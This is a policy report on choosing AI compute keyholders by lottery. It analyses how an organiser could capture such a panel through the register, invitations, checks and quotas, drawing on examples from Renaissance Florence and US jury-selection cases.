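# Who Runs the Lottery When Citizens Are Chosen as AI Compute Keyholders

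## Citizen keyholders and the steps of a lottery

A compute keyholder is a person whose approval counts towards permission to use a large AI computing cluster. Under a keyholder scheme, a company or government agency would need several such approvals, usually cryptographic signatures, before the chips would start a very large training run. No person or office could then use the cluster alone. Most writers who propose such schemes would give the keys to governments, regulators or auditors, but the keys could also go to ordinary citizens chosen by lot, a method called sortition. Courts use sortition to fill juries, and governments use it to fill citizens' assemblies, which meet for weeks or months to study a public question and make recommendations.

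The organiser of the lottery (the authority that orders it, together with any contractor that carries it out) decides who can be drawn, which groups must have seats, how the draw works and who fills a vacancy. Those decisions might give the organiser control of the keys in practice, even if the law gives it to the citizens. No citizen keyholder body appears to exist, so the evidence has to come from citizens' assemblies, juries, the commissions that redraw electoral districts, the systems that assign judges to court cases, and the governance of the internet.

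### How several people would approve a use of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why governments might regulate AI through computing power. Large clusters are hard to hide, an owner can restrict access to chips far more easily than to data or algorithms, and anyone with access to a machine can count the operations it performs. One enforcement idea in the paper is multiparty control. Developers could no longer decide alone to start the riskiest training runs, or some large jobs that use finished models. Several parties would have votes or vetoes, and the chips would process a workload only after all the parties had signed it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body as the parties. They compare the arrangement with permissive action links,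 the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to open. They call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios may justify it.

An approval would go roughly as follows. The developer writes an exact description of the run. Each keyholder studies it, and those who approve sign it with a private key that only they hold. A security component attached to the chips checks the signatures against a stored list of keyholders and unlocks the run if enough are valid. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this check for chip firmware, in which a processor sealed in with each AI chip would accept a new set of rules only if a quorum (*k* of *n* authorised parties) had signed it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to licences for particular training runs,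 which all or a majority of a set of governments would have to sign.

According to the second of those reports, a remote "stop" order is unreliable because the chips' owner controls which messages reach them and can block it. Only a permission that the chips need to run, and that lapses unless somebody renews it, works as an off switch. This matters for any lottery because silence then has to count as refusal, so an empty seat, or a keyholder who is ill or has lost a key, has the same effect as a no vote.

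*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms for controlling AI chips and put multiparty control in the lowest class of readiness, with no prototype. Several of the open problems it lists are engineering ones, such as managing the keys and handling a signatory who does not respond. It also lists the institutional problem of how to select the signatories.

### Why anyone would divide the control

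The worry behind these proposals is partly about accidents and partly about power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which deals with power, argues that leaders who want to seize a state have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that need. One of its three risk factors is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials, or even one person, might be able to use millions of highly capable AI systems for strategy, weapons design and hacking while everyone else had much less. Forethought therefore recommends spreading authority over AI development among boards, employees, companies, governments and allied countries, but does not list citizens chosen by lot. It also suggests that projects using a lot of compute might need sign-off from more people than smaller ones do.

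Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was more concerned with buying time. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI started to look catastrophic. If rules on legal liability proved too weak, industrial AI chips could carry a component that let them keep running only if three major international bodies all signed every week. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Each signature would cover every device, so the signatories could not favour particular users.

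That last feature separates Buterin's design from the other two. Under his rule, signatories can only keep everything on or turn everything off, whereas signatories who approve individual runs can help a friend and hinder a rival. The power to approve individual runs is much more tempting to an organiser with interests of its own, and keyholders would have it under most of the proposals.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that dividing control also has a drawback, because a rule that stops one actor from going ahead alone also lets every veto holder stop everyone else. Whether power has really spread depends on who holds the vetoes and how they got them.

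### Proposals for citizens chosen by lot

A separate group of writers wants the public to help govern AI, and most of them favour sortition. Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang made an early case in Fortune (2023), citing the Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion and the French conventions on climate and the end of life. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, holds that people selected by lottery can and should shape how companies develop and deploy AI. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne goes further and proposes standing bodies, with parallel juries for different parts of the problem, including one for safety review, and a further jury to settle conflicts between them. In June 2026, Kevin Frazier proposed in Tech Policy Press a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would serve two-year terms after three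 months of training. They would choose among constitutions for AI systems (documents that set out how a system should behave) but not write them.

None of these proposals gives citizens the power to sign off on the use of compute. The nearest is One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, in which assemblies chosen by lot would set red lines for AI, but existing governments would enforce them, partly by controlling the supply of advanced chips. The proposal expressly excludes individual classified operations from the assemblies' control. Compute appears only as a penalty in Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, where countries that refused to join a global AI constitution might lose favourable chip-supply arrangements. The citizen keyholder thus combines two existing ideas, and nobody appears to have proposed the combination in full.

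Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to setting values in advance and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly, but badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents or choosing a response in an emergency. Such work is urgent and specialised, and it may involve information too dangerous to share widely. This objection is strong against citizens who would have to react to an incident within hours, but weaker against those who approve a training run planned months ahead, because they have time to hear experts. Secrecy is still a problem for the second group, because they have to learn a good deal about a run to approve it.

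*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks arrangements by how much power citizens have, from level 0, where an authority decides alone, to level 5. Citizens advise at level 1 and make binding decisions at level 3. At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when some condition arises, such as a company's plan to deploy a new model. A keyholder panel would fit level 4 if every run above a certain size needed its consent. Democratic bodies also control when and how such processes take place only at level 5. A level 4 panel can therefore have real authority over compute while somebody else decides how to choose its members.

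### An example: twelve keyholders, eight approvals

The rest of this report uses the example of a country that requires approval from a panel of 12 citizen keyholders for any training run above a certain size. The threshold is 8 signatures. Five refusals (12 − 8 + 1) are enough to block a run, because they leave only seven possible signatures.

A panel member is friendly if they would vote as the organiser wishes. With four or fewer friendly members, the organiser needs other members' votes to block or approve a run. With five to seven, it can block any run alone but still needs other votes to approve one. With eight or more, it can do both alone, since at most four members could refuse. Blocking therefore takes three fewer friendly members than approving. If the cluster needed regular renewals, as Buterin's chips do, five refusals would also shut down work already in progress, and an organiser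 with five friendly members could trade their consent for something it wanted.

### The seven steps

A modern lottery has more stages than the draw that people picture. In order, with the organiser's decision at each, they are:

1. The sampling frame. The organiser chooses the list or register from which to find people (an electoral roll, say, or a file of postal addresses) and sets the rules on who is eligible. Nobody missing from the frame can become a keyholder.
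2. The invitation. It decides how many people on the frame to contact, how to pick them, what to tell them about the job, what to pay, and how hard to chase those who do not answer.
3. The pool. People who accept, and who pass any checks, form the pool for the final draw. The organiser decides what the checks are and who fails them.
4. The quotas. It picks the characteristics that matter, such as age, sex or region, and sets a minimum and maximum number of seats for each, for example between five and seven women among the twelve.
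5. The draw. It chooses the method, the source of randomness and how much outsiders can see. With the quotas, the method also fixes each person's selection probability, the chance that a given member of the pool gets a seat.
6. Replacement. It decides what counts as leaving, who may remove a member, and whether the seat goes to an alternate chosen in advance or to someone new.
7. The issue of keys. It decides how the people drawn prove who they are, who makes their keys and when an old key stops working. A fair panel is no use if somebody else keeps copies.

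The lottery uses quotas because people can decline to serve. Jury service is compulsory in many countries, but assemblies normally rely on volunteers, who differ from the general public. a16z crypto's *Algorithms for fair, manipulation-robust, and transparent sortition* explains that a plain draw from the pool of volunteers would reproduce that difference on the panel, which is why organisers use more elaborate methods.

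Two bodies with different interests may also share the organiser's role. Ovadya and colleagues note that outside specialists such as Involve and MASS LBP often run these processes, a role roughly like that of a voting-system supplier. A ministry might choose the frame and the quotas while a contractor sends the letters and runs the draw.

### What a lottery keeps out

The a16z crypto talk lists three arguments for lotteries: a panel chosen by lot tends to resemble the population, everyone eligible has an equal opportunity to serve, and neither organisers nor participants can easily subvert the choice. The third matters most here, and two political theorists have explained why lotteries are hard to subvert.

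In *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008), Oliver Dowlen describes the centre of every lottery as a "blind break". People decide what goes into the lottery before the break, and they act on the result afterwards. No human judgement operates during the break, so wisdom, loyalty and malice cannot affect the result. Dowlen calls this arational, meaning that it involves no reasoning, good or bad. He concludes from the history of Athens and the Italian city republics that the great political use of lots was to stop factions and patrons from controlling who got public office.

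Peter Stone reaches a similar conclusion by asking what justifies deciding by lottery. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), he argues that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of a choice, but only by excluding all reasons. That is a real drawback when there are good reasons to prefer one candidate to another. A lottery makes sense when no good reasons remain for choosing between candidates, or when the danger from bad reasons is greater than the loss of good ones.

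There are good reasons to want keyholders who can follow a technical briefing, keep a secret and turn down a bribe. A random draw can't select for these qualities, so an organiser that cares about them will use eligibility rules and background checks. But those steps involve judgement, so they can also let back in the bad reasons for choosing people that a draw excludes. A check for "reliability" may be a sincere test of discretion, or it may remove people who distrust the government, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

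A lottery therefore protects only the step it covers. Suppose the organiser assembles a pool of 15 people, 11 of them friendly, and then draws the 12 keyholders fairly in front of television cameras. Only four people in the pool are not friendly, so any draw will seat at least eight who are. The organiser can also control the outcome after the blind break if it may dismiss members and pick their successors. Many lotteries for assemblies have two random steps, one to choose whom to invite and one to choose the panel, which reduces the room for judgement but does not eliminate it.

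### When the organiser is the real keyholder

The organiser is the real keyholder if its choices in the selection can reliably fill 8 seats with friendly people, or the 5 needed to block.

Two words in it, "choices" and "reliably", need care. "Choices" matters because if most of the public already agrees with the organiser, a fair lottery will often produce eight friendly members without the organiser doing anything to bring this about. One test is whether the organiser could have got the opposite result if it had wanted to, by using a different register or different quotas or by removing different people. If so, the organiser holds the power rather than the public. "Reliably" matters because a lucky draw does not give the organiser control. An organiser that gets five friendly members once in twenty attempts does not hold a veto, unless it can repeat the attempt in secret until it succeeds.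 The chance that a single draw produces five or eight friendly members depends mainly on the share of friendly people in the pool.

The test applies even if the organiser acts in good faith. An organiser might choose a frame because it was cheap, or a background check because the security services already had one, and end up with a panel that shares its outlook. An organiser that wants a particular vote also doesn't need to know how any individual would vote. It can select on a characteristic that correlates with that vote, such as past employment in government, if the rules allow it.

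## Deciding who can be drawn

Even a perfectly random draw reflects the make-up of its pool, and the result is harder to challenge because the draw is visibly fair. For a panel of 12, we can easily calculate how much control a group would gain from having a given share of supporters in the pool.

### The arithmetic of capture

If we treat each of the 12 seats as a separate random draw from a large pool in which a share *p* of people are friendly, the chance of exactly *k* friendly keyholders is C(12, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*), where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* seats out of 12. The sum for *k* = 8 to 12 is the chance that the organiser can approve runs alone, and the sum for *k* = 5 to 12 is the chance that it can block them alone.

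If 40 per cent of a pool is friendly, the chance that friendly people fill exactly eight of 12 seats is 4.2 per cent. There are 495 ways to choose the eight seats, and each has a probability of about 0.000085 of being the exact set they fill. The chance of nine to twelve friendly members adds another 1.5 percentage points, so the chance of at least eight is 5.7 per cent. The same calculation gives the following results for other pools and rules.

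| Panel and threshold | Friendly seats needed | 20% of pool friendly | 40% friendly | 60% friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 members, 8 approvals | 8 to approve | 0.06% | 5.7% | 44% |
| | 5 to block | 7% | 56% | 94% |
| 12 members, 7 approvals | 7 to approve | 0.4% | 16% | 67% |
| | 6 to block | 2% | 33% | 84% |
| 12 members, 9 approvals | 9 to approve | 0.006% | 1.5% | 23% |
| | 4 to block | 21% | 77% | 98% |
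| 24 members, 16 approvals | 16 to approve | under 0.001% | 0.8% | 33% |
| | 9 to block | 4% | 67% | 99% |

The power to block is much easier to capture than the power to approve because it takes three fewer seats. If 40 per cent of the pool is friendly, the draw yields 4.8 friendly keyholders on average, just short of the five needed to block but well short of the eight needed to approve. The organiser has an even chance of a veto once about 38 per cent of the pool is friendly, but needs about 62 per cent for an even chance of controlling approvals. To succeed reliably, meaning 19 times in 20, the organiser needs about 61 per cent for a veto and 82 per cent for approvals.

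Raising the threshold makes it harder for an organiser to force a run through but easier to block one. If nine approvals are required instead of eight, an organiser with a 40 per cent pool can almost never approve a run alone, but it can block one three times out of four. If seven are required, it loses much of its power to block and gains some power to approve. The right threshold depends on whether a country is more worried about a training run that should never have happened or about an organiser that can threaten to block every run until its demands are met.

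Doubling the panel to 24, with 16 approvals required, cuts the chance of capturing approval in the 40 per cent pool from 5.7 per cent to 0.8 per cent. But it raises the chance of capturing the veto from 56 per cent to 67 per cent, because the nine seats needed to block are 37.5 per cent of the larger panel, less than the friendly share of the pool. More seats make the panel follow the pool more closely, which protects the public against an unrepresentative draw from an honest pool but not against a rigged pool.

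The formula is slightly wrong for real lotteries because it allows the same person to be drawn twice. In a pool of 120 people, 48 of them friendly, it gives a 5.7 per cent chance of eight or more friendly keyholders, while the exact chance is 4.8 per cent. The error is serious in very small pools. For the pool of 15 described earlier, with 11 friendly people, the formula gives 81 per cent when the exact chance is 100 per cent.

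### How a pool comes to differ from the public

If a fifth of the public is friendly, friendly people will make up two fifths of the pool only if they are about 2.7 times as likely as everyone else to enter it. A single decision would rarely have so large an effect, but the effects of successive decisions multiply. For example, a register might cover 90 per cent of friendly people and 75 per cent of others. If 6 per cent of the friendly people invited and 4 per cent of the others accept, and 90 per cent and 60 per cent of those then pass a background check, friendly people would be 1.2, 1.5 and 1.5 times as likely to get through the three stages, or 2.7 times as likely overall. This would raise the organiser's chance of a veto from 7 per cent to 56 per cent, and the organiser could defend each step on its own.

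The organiser first chooses a register from which to draw people. FIDE's *Organising a Democratic Lottery*, a guide from a European non-profit that designs citizens' assemblies, lists the usual choices: the electoral roll, a population register, a list of postal addresses, randomly generated phone numbers, or door-to-door recruitment. Each leaves some people out. An electoral roll omits foreign residents and anyone who has not registered to vote, while an address list omits people with no fixed home. An organiser that knew how opinions on AI differed between these groups could choose the register that favoured its own views, and could truthfully say that other organisers use the same one.

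The invitation probably leaves more room to skew the pool, because so few people say yes. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2 to 5 per cent of those contacted are willing to serve. In its mathematical model, each person has their own probability of joining the pool when invited. Suppose one-fifth of the public were friendly, and that probability were 8 per cent for friendly people and 3 per cent for everyone else. The overall response would be an unremarkable 4 per cent, but two-fifths of the pool would be friendly, even without any tampering. The final selection cannot always correct such a skew because, as Flanigan and colleagues point out, some pools contain no representative panel, whatever algorithm is used.

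An organiser can influence these rates. FIDE suggests a pool of about ten times the number of seats, so a panel of 12 would need 120 volunteers. That would take 2,400 invitations at a 5 per cent response rate, or 6,000 at 2 per cent. The guide recommends sending extra letters to places where people seldom reply, such as poor or rural areas. This corrects a known bias, but an organiser could use the same technique to favour districts that share their politics. Pay, usually €50 to €100 a day, and the wording of the invitation also affect who responds. A letter about protecting the country from foreign AI would probably attract different volunteers from one about restraining technology companies. Recruitment staff can also change the pool on their own initiative. Ireland stopped recruiting for its assemblies door to door after some polling-company staff skipped doors and signed up whoever was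 easy to reach.

Eligibility rules then remove some people from the pool. Assemblies typically exclude paid politicians, and some have also excluded judges and senior civil servants. A keyholder panel would need a longer list, since it would make little sense to let an AI company's employees vote on that company's training runs, or officials vote on runs that their own ministry wanted. A rule against any financial interest in AI, taken literally, would exclude everyone whose pension fund owns shares in a chip maker. Somebody has to decide which interests count, and whether a spouse's job or a former employer does.

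That discretion is more useful to the organiser than the rule itself. The organiser could treat an academic who has criticised AI companies as biased and a retired defence official as merely experienced, and give a plausible reason for both. Some American redistricting commissions go further and let party leaders strike names from the pool without giving reasons. A fixed rule that applies to everyone, such as "no employment at a licensed AI developer in the past five years", may exclude a few suitable people, but outsiders can check whether the organiser has followed it.

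### Florence and the men who filled the bags

The best-documented case of people capturing a lottery by controlling its pool comes from Florence, which chose its highest officials by lot from 1328. These were the Signoria, made up of eight priors and a standard-bearer of justice, and two advisory colleges of 12 and 16 men. Terms were short, two months for a prior, so that no family could hold power for long.

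*Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describes how the lottery worked. Neighbourhoods and guilds submitted lists of citizens, and a commission voted on the names by majority. The current holders of the top offices sat on the commission with 80 prominent citizens chosen by the government, so those in power had a large say over who could succeed them. Slips with the approved names went into separate bags for each office, neighbourhood and group of guilds. A notary then drew names while the office-holders watched.

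The physical security was good. A photograph in *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows leather bags from a 1431 draw, painted with the arms of the city's quarters, and the name slips rolled up and tied. Between draws, the bags stayed locked up in the sacristy of Santa Croce, according to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* of the same records. Historians think the draws were random until at least the late 1420s.

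A man whose name was drawn took office only if the notary confirmed that he was alive, old enough, present in the city and up to date with his taxes, and that neither he nor a close relative had served too recently. Between 1393 and 1479 the notaries made 34,546 draws to fill 10,375 terms, so only about three draws in ten led to a seat. Many draws failed for mundane reasons, such as the man's death. But rejections for unpaid tax rose from the end of the 1420s, after the city had compiled a thorough register of household wealth, and Belloc and colleagues cannot rule out that some were political.

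The groups in power had been manipulating the bags for decades before the Medici. From about 1387 they filled half of the priors' seats reserved for the major guilds from a small bag, the *borsellino*, which held the names of men they trusted. The registers show that officials had to draw fewer names from this bag than from the ordinary ones before finding somebody who could serve because, as Brown University explains, there was little point in preselecting men who would turn out to be ineligible.

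Officials called *accoppiatori* decided which approved names went into the bags. Florence had used them occasionally since the 1340s, and they became a main instrument of Medici rule, though not in every year. In September 1433, Rinaldo degli Albizzi's faction had Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the banking family, arrested and banished. A year later a new Signoria called an assembly of citizens, which approved a special commission that recalled Cosimo and exiled Albizzi. Florence then vetted candidates again and filled new bags. The registers give no names for the Signoria for the draws of October 1433 and October 1434, which each came just after one faction's victory. This may mean that both factions had filled the offices *a mano* (by hand), which amounted to appointment.

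From then on the lottery's formal rules stayed the same, but its results changed. Belloc and colleagues, who rely on the historian Nicolai Rubinstein for the mechanics of the manipulation, combined the draw records with a list of which families had supported or opposed the Medici in 1426. Under Medici rule, a man's surname and his family's side predicted his chance of office much better than before. Allied families gained many posts, while opposing families lost posts or disappeared from government. The list covers only one year, so it misses families that later changed sides. The study also measures the lottery's results, not the individual decisions about the bags. Still, it is hard to explain why allegiance became so much more predictive if the pool had stayed neutral.

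The Medici seldom held the top offices themselves, and an organiser would not need to hold a key either. The regime also brought more than a hundred new families into government, out of about five hundred in all. Someone counting families would have thought Florence was opening up, even though the range of loyalties had narrowed.

Control of the pool was profitable for the Medici faction. Before Medici rule, citizens of all factions who lent money to the republic earned roughly the same interest, but under the Medici, members of their faction earned significantly higher rates. Keyholders who approve individual training runs could do similar favours for a friendly company.

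### Hand-picked jurors in Texas

American courts have had to decide how an outsider can show that somebody has skewed a selection pool. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how Texas chose grand juries, which decide whether to charge a suspect. The state's "key man" system clearly gave officials discretion. A judge appointed three to five commissioners, who picked 15 to 20 people from around the county. The judge then questioned those who appeared until 12 qualified. Jurors had to be literate and have no felony convictions, but they also had to be "of sound mind and good moral character", which was largely a matter of opinion.

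Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican-American convicted in Hidalgo County, compared the census with the grand jury records. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1 per cent of the population but only 39 per cent of the people summoned over 11 years. The Court held that a gap this large, together with a selection method so open to abuse, created a presumption of intentional discrimination that the state had to rebut. The state lost after calling the judge who had appointed the jury commissioners but not the commissioners themselves, who were the only people who could have explained their choices.

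The Court refused to assume that Mexican-Americans would not discriminate against their own group. Texas had argued that they would not, because they held many elected posts in the county and three of the five commissioners had Spanish surnames. A diverse selection committee is therefore weak evidence of a fair pool, though a keyholder organiser might try to use it the same way.

The ruling did not abolish the key-man system. The method of proof worked because surnames gave a usable measure of ethnicity and there were 11 years of records. A new keyholder panel would have no such records, and no register shows whether a person would vote as the organiser wishes.

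### The missing names in Kent County

The second American case resulted from a software error rather than hand-picking. In April 2001 Kent County, Michigan, replaced the vendor's software it used to summon jurors with a program written by its own IT department, to save on fees. The state supplied a file of 456,435 adults with a driving licence or identity card. Because of a wrong setting, the program picked at random from only 118,169 of them, about 26 per cent. This account comes from Justice Brian Zahra's majority opinion for the Michigan Supreme Court in *People v. Bryant*, cited here as Zahra (2012).

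The shortened list contained too many people from some postal districts and too few from others, and the underrepresented districts had more African-American residents. Paul Stephenson, a statistician appointed by the trial court, estimated the effect from the postal codes on the summonses. Of 3,898 summonses sent from January to March 2002, about 163, or 4.17 per cent, went to African-Americans. They made up 8.25 per cent of the adult population, so a proportional share would have been about 322. Stephenson found essentially no chance that the difference was due to luck. The fault lasted about 15 months, according to Michigan Courts' *Jury Selection*.

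Nobody alleged fraud, and there was a believable innocent explanation. But someone who wanted fewer African-American jurors could have entered the same setting on purpose, with identical results. The program did not use race and the random selection worked, yet most of the county was missing. Lists of the people summoned can show that something went wrong, but not whether anyone intended it. To establish intent, an investigator needs to know who changed the program, when, and what they knew about the order of the names in the file.

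The first explanation to reach the court was wrong. When the defendant objected that only one of 45 potential jurors was African-American, the judge ruled that the selection system was race-neutral and that African-Americans were choosing not to take part. That sounded sensible because low response is a common problem. An organiser with a lopsided pool of volunteers could give the same explanation every time.

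A single jury could not have revealed the fault. Stephenson calculated that about 10 per cent of groups of 45 would include no more than one African-American even if the summonses had gone out fairly. The error made such groups roughly four times as likely, but only the months of records confirmed the error. Officials found it in June 2002, after investigating why so many jurors came from certain districts. By then, some defendants had lost their chance to complain. In the case behind the Sixth Circuit's *Garcia-Dorantes v. Warren* (2015), Michigan's courts rejected a defendant's claim because he had not objected before his 2001 trial, although the error became public only when a newspaper reported it the next year.

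The Michigan Supreme Court agreed that the exclusion was systematic and that intent did not matter. It reinstated the conviction anyway, because it judged the shortfall too small to be unfair. One of its measures was the difference in percentage points, which was 4.08, and courts generally require more than 10. As Zahra concedes, a group that makes up 8.25 per cent of the population could be missing from the pool entirely without reaching that figure. A keyholder scheme with the same test would let an organiser remove every small group it distrusted.

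### What would take the choice away

The simplest remedy is for the legislature to name the register in law. This stops the organiser from choosing a convenient one, but it gives the choice to whoever drafts the law, who may also have preferences about AI. A law on its own also can't ensure that the draw uses the whole list. Kent County received a proper list of 456,435 names from the state, but only 118,169 were loaded into the draw because of a computer error. American federal courts must follow written plans for random selection from a fair cross-section of the community, yet a defendant in one U.S. District Court case alleged that the clerk had used a wrong formula to divide the summonses among five areas. A second rule could require the organiser to publish the number of names received and the number loaded into the draw. This would take very little effort, and it would have let anyone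 who compared the two numbers catch Kent County's error on the first day.

Making service compulsory goes further, because it removes most of the difference between the people invited and the people who accept. If everyone on a complete register had to serve when drawn, an organiser with a fifth of the public on its side would be back to a 7 per cent chance of a veto. The size of this benefit depends on the exemptions, because a duty that people can easily escape produces something close to a pool of volunteers. Zahra recounts two older cases from jury service. Louisiana called women only if they had filed a written request, and in one district, where women were 53 per cent of the population, 12 of the 1,800 people drawn over nearly a year were women. In a Missouri county, women were on the list but could be exempted if they asked, and they made up 14.5 per cent of potential jurors, compared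 with 54 per cent of the population.

Keyholding would also be a harder duty to enforce than a week on a jury. It might last years and involve secrets, and because silence counts as refusal, a conscript who ignored the requests would in effect be voting no. Five conscripts who did this could block every training run in the country. A reasonable compromise would be to require everyone invited to reply, and to let them decline by giving a reason from a short list. The organiser would then have data on everyone it contacted. At present organisers usually know the characteristics only of those who volunteer, so Flanigan and colleagues had to estimate participation rates with the help of a separate public survey.

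Publication makes the remaining choices visible. DemocracyNext recommends that assemblies publish their random selection method, but a sound method can still draw from a flawed list. A keyholder organiser should therefore also publish the make-up of the register, the invited group and the pool, with the number of people it rejected at each step and the reasons. Florence recorded why drawn candidates failed to take office, and historians can study the manipulation today largely because of those records. Michigan's file did not record race, and the court's voluntary surveys of jurors were nearly useless; on one day in January 2002, only 3 of 77 people filled them in. Totals by age, sex and region would also not reveal that a pool had been chosen for its loyalty, just as a count of new families would not have revealed this in Florence.

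That leaves comparison by outsiders, which is more reliable when the group they examine is large. Suppose Kent County's bias appeared in a pool of 120 potential keyholders. A group with 8.25 per cent of the population should have about ten members in the pool, and the bias would cut that to five. But an unbiased selection would also produce five or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so the organiser could blame bad luck. Among several thousand invitations, the same bias would be unmistakable. Auditors should therefore test the register and the invitations, where the numbers are large, rather than wait for the 12 people who get keys.

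They should also ask about opinions. An independent pollster could put the same few questions about AI policy to the pool and to a random sample of the public. People may hide their views, and their answers only roughly predict how they would vote on a particular run. But moving a pool from 20 to 40 per cent friendly is a large change in outlook, and a competent survey with 120 respondents should detect it if the questions are related to the votes at all.

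When an auditor finds a gap, the response should not depend on proof of intent, which the Kent County case shows would be hard to get. *Castaneda* offers a better rule, under which the organiser has to explain the gap once it is large enough, and the people who made the choices have to testify. For a keyholder panel, the organiser should give that explanation before anyone receives a key, and should rebuild the pool if the explanation fails. The organiser also has to freeze the list before the draw, because the audit is worthless if names can change after the audit.

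## Setting quotas for who must be on the panel

Quotas correct for differences between volunteers and the public. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, give college graduates as an example of a group more likely to accept an invitation. If graduates are a third of adults but three-fifths of the volunteers, a draw without quotas for 12 seats will select about seven graduates on average instead of four.

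Quotas also guard against a panel that is unbalanced by chance. According to *Paper: No Stratification Without Representation* (2019), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, a draw for the Irish citizens' assembly that ignored gender would have had about a 15 per cent chance of seating 45 or fewer women and at least 54 men. Imbalances are proportionally larger on a small panel. With 12 seats and a pool split evenly between the sexes, one sex would take nine or more seats in about 15 per cent of draws.

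The correction makes people's chances unequal. Suppose a pool of 120 contains 72 graduates, and the quotas give graduates four seats and everyone else eight. Graduates then have a 5.6 per cent chance of a seat on average, and non-graduates have a 16.7 per cent chance. Flanigan and colleagues find that real quotas almost always have this effect, because people from groups that rarely volunteer need better odds of selection when they do volunteer.

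### A quota table for 12 seats

A quota applies to one value of one characteristic, such as "60 and over" for age. For each characteristic *f* and value *v*, the organiser sets a lower limit ℓ(*f*, *v*) and an upper limit *u*(*f*, *v*). The panel is valid only if ℓ(*f*, *v*) ≤ *n*(*f*, *v*) ≤ *u*(*f*, *v*) for every pair, where *n*(*f*, *v*) is the number of panel members with that value. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) uses this definition and treats panel size as one more quota, whose limits here would both be 12.

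The table below shows quotas for an imaginary country, which rounds each group's exact share of seats to the nearest whole number and allows one seat more or fewer.

| Characteristic | Value | Share of adults | Exact share of 12 seats | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 51% | 6.1 | 5 | 7 |
| | Men | 49% | 5.9 | 5 | 7 |
| Age | 18–34 | 27% | 3.2 | 2 | 4 |
| | 35–59 | 42% | 5.0 | 4 | 6 |
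| | 60 and over | 31% | 3.7 | 3 | 5 |
| Education | Degree | 34% | 4.1 | 3 | 5 |
| | No degree | 66% | 7.9 | 7 | 9 |
| Home | Capital region | 20% | 2.4 | 1 | 3 |
| | Other towns and cities | 55% | 6.6 | 6 | 8 |
| | Countryside | 25% | 3.0 | 2 | 4 |

Together, these limits rule out most panels. Even if the pool matched the public exactly and the four characteristics were unrelated, only about 6 per cent of plain random draws would meet all ten quotas. If the organiser required the exact rounded numbers, about one draw in 3,800 would meet them.

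### What the organiser can choose

The organiser first decides which characteristics count. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* lists the usual ones as gender, age, location and some measure of social and economic position, such as education. Others depend on the place. FIDE describes an assembly in Mostar, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, with seats in proportion to the city's Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and one in Northern Ireland that used a proxy for religion. The ten real panels that Flanigan and colleagues studied used four to eight characteristics each. Every value of a characteristic has its own limits, so a typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), which draws on 86 real lotteries.

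FIDE accepts any criterion that the organiser can justify. This is a weak limit for a keyholder panel, because an organiser could plausibly justify reserving seats for engineers, veterans, people who live near data centres, or public employees.

The organiser also decides where one category ends and the next begins. Climate Assembly UK, which Parliament commissioned, filled 110 seats in 2020 using seven criteria, one of them concern about climate change. Its organisers deliberately gave 19 seats to people who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned, about three more than their combined 14.4 per cent share of the public would have given them. The Guardian, quoted in University College London's *Enabling and Grounding the Growth of Citizens' Assemblies in the UK*, reported that 17 per cent of participants were climate sceptics. But 16 of the 19 were only "not very concerned". The "not at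 all concerned" got three seats, when their share of the population would have given them nearly six. The organisers published the figures for both groups, so anyone could see this. A keyholder organiser that published only a combined figure could fill the seats meant for critics of AI with the mildest critics in the pool.

A third decision is how wide to make the limits, and a small panel, such as one of 12, needs wide ones. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which selects a representative panel from people who rate AI models' answers, allowed each group to vary by 10 per cent from its target. Valid panels existed with 145 seats and seven attributes. With 145 seats, a group with a fifth of the population may have 27 to 31. On a panel of 12, the same group's exact share is 2.4 seats, and 10 per cent either way gives a range of 2.16 to 2.64, which contains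 no whole number. In the table above, the capital region may have one seat or three, depending on the pool and on the algorithm that picks the panel.

### Quotas on opinion

Some organisers also set quotas for what people think. University College London reports that all the large official assemblies in the UK have done so, following an experiment with an assembly on Brexit in 2017. Remain voters were slightly more likely than Leave voters to accept the invitation to that assembly. The organisers corrected for this, and according to Involve, the charity that ran the assembly, 52 per cent of its members had voted Leave and 48 per cent Remain, as in the referendum. A later assembly on social care had quotas for views on the size of the state, and one in Scotland had quotas for views on independence and Brexit.

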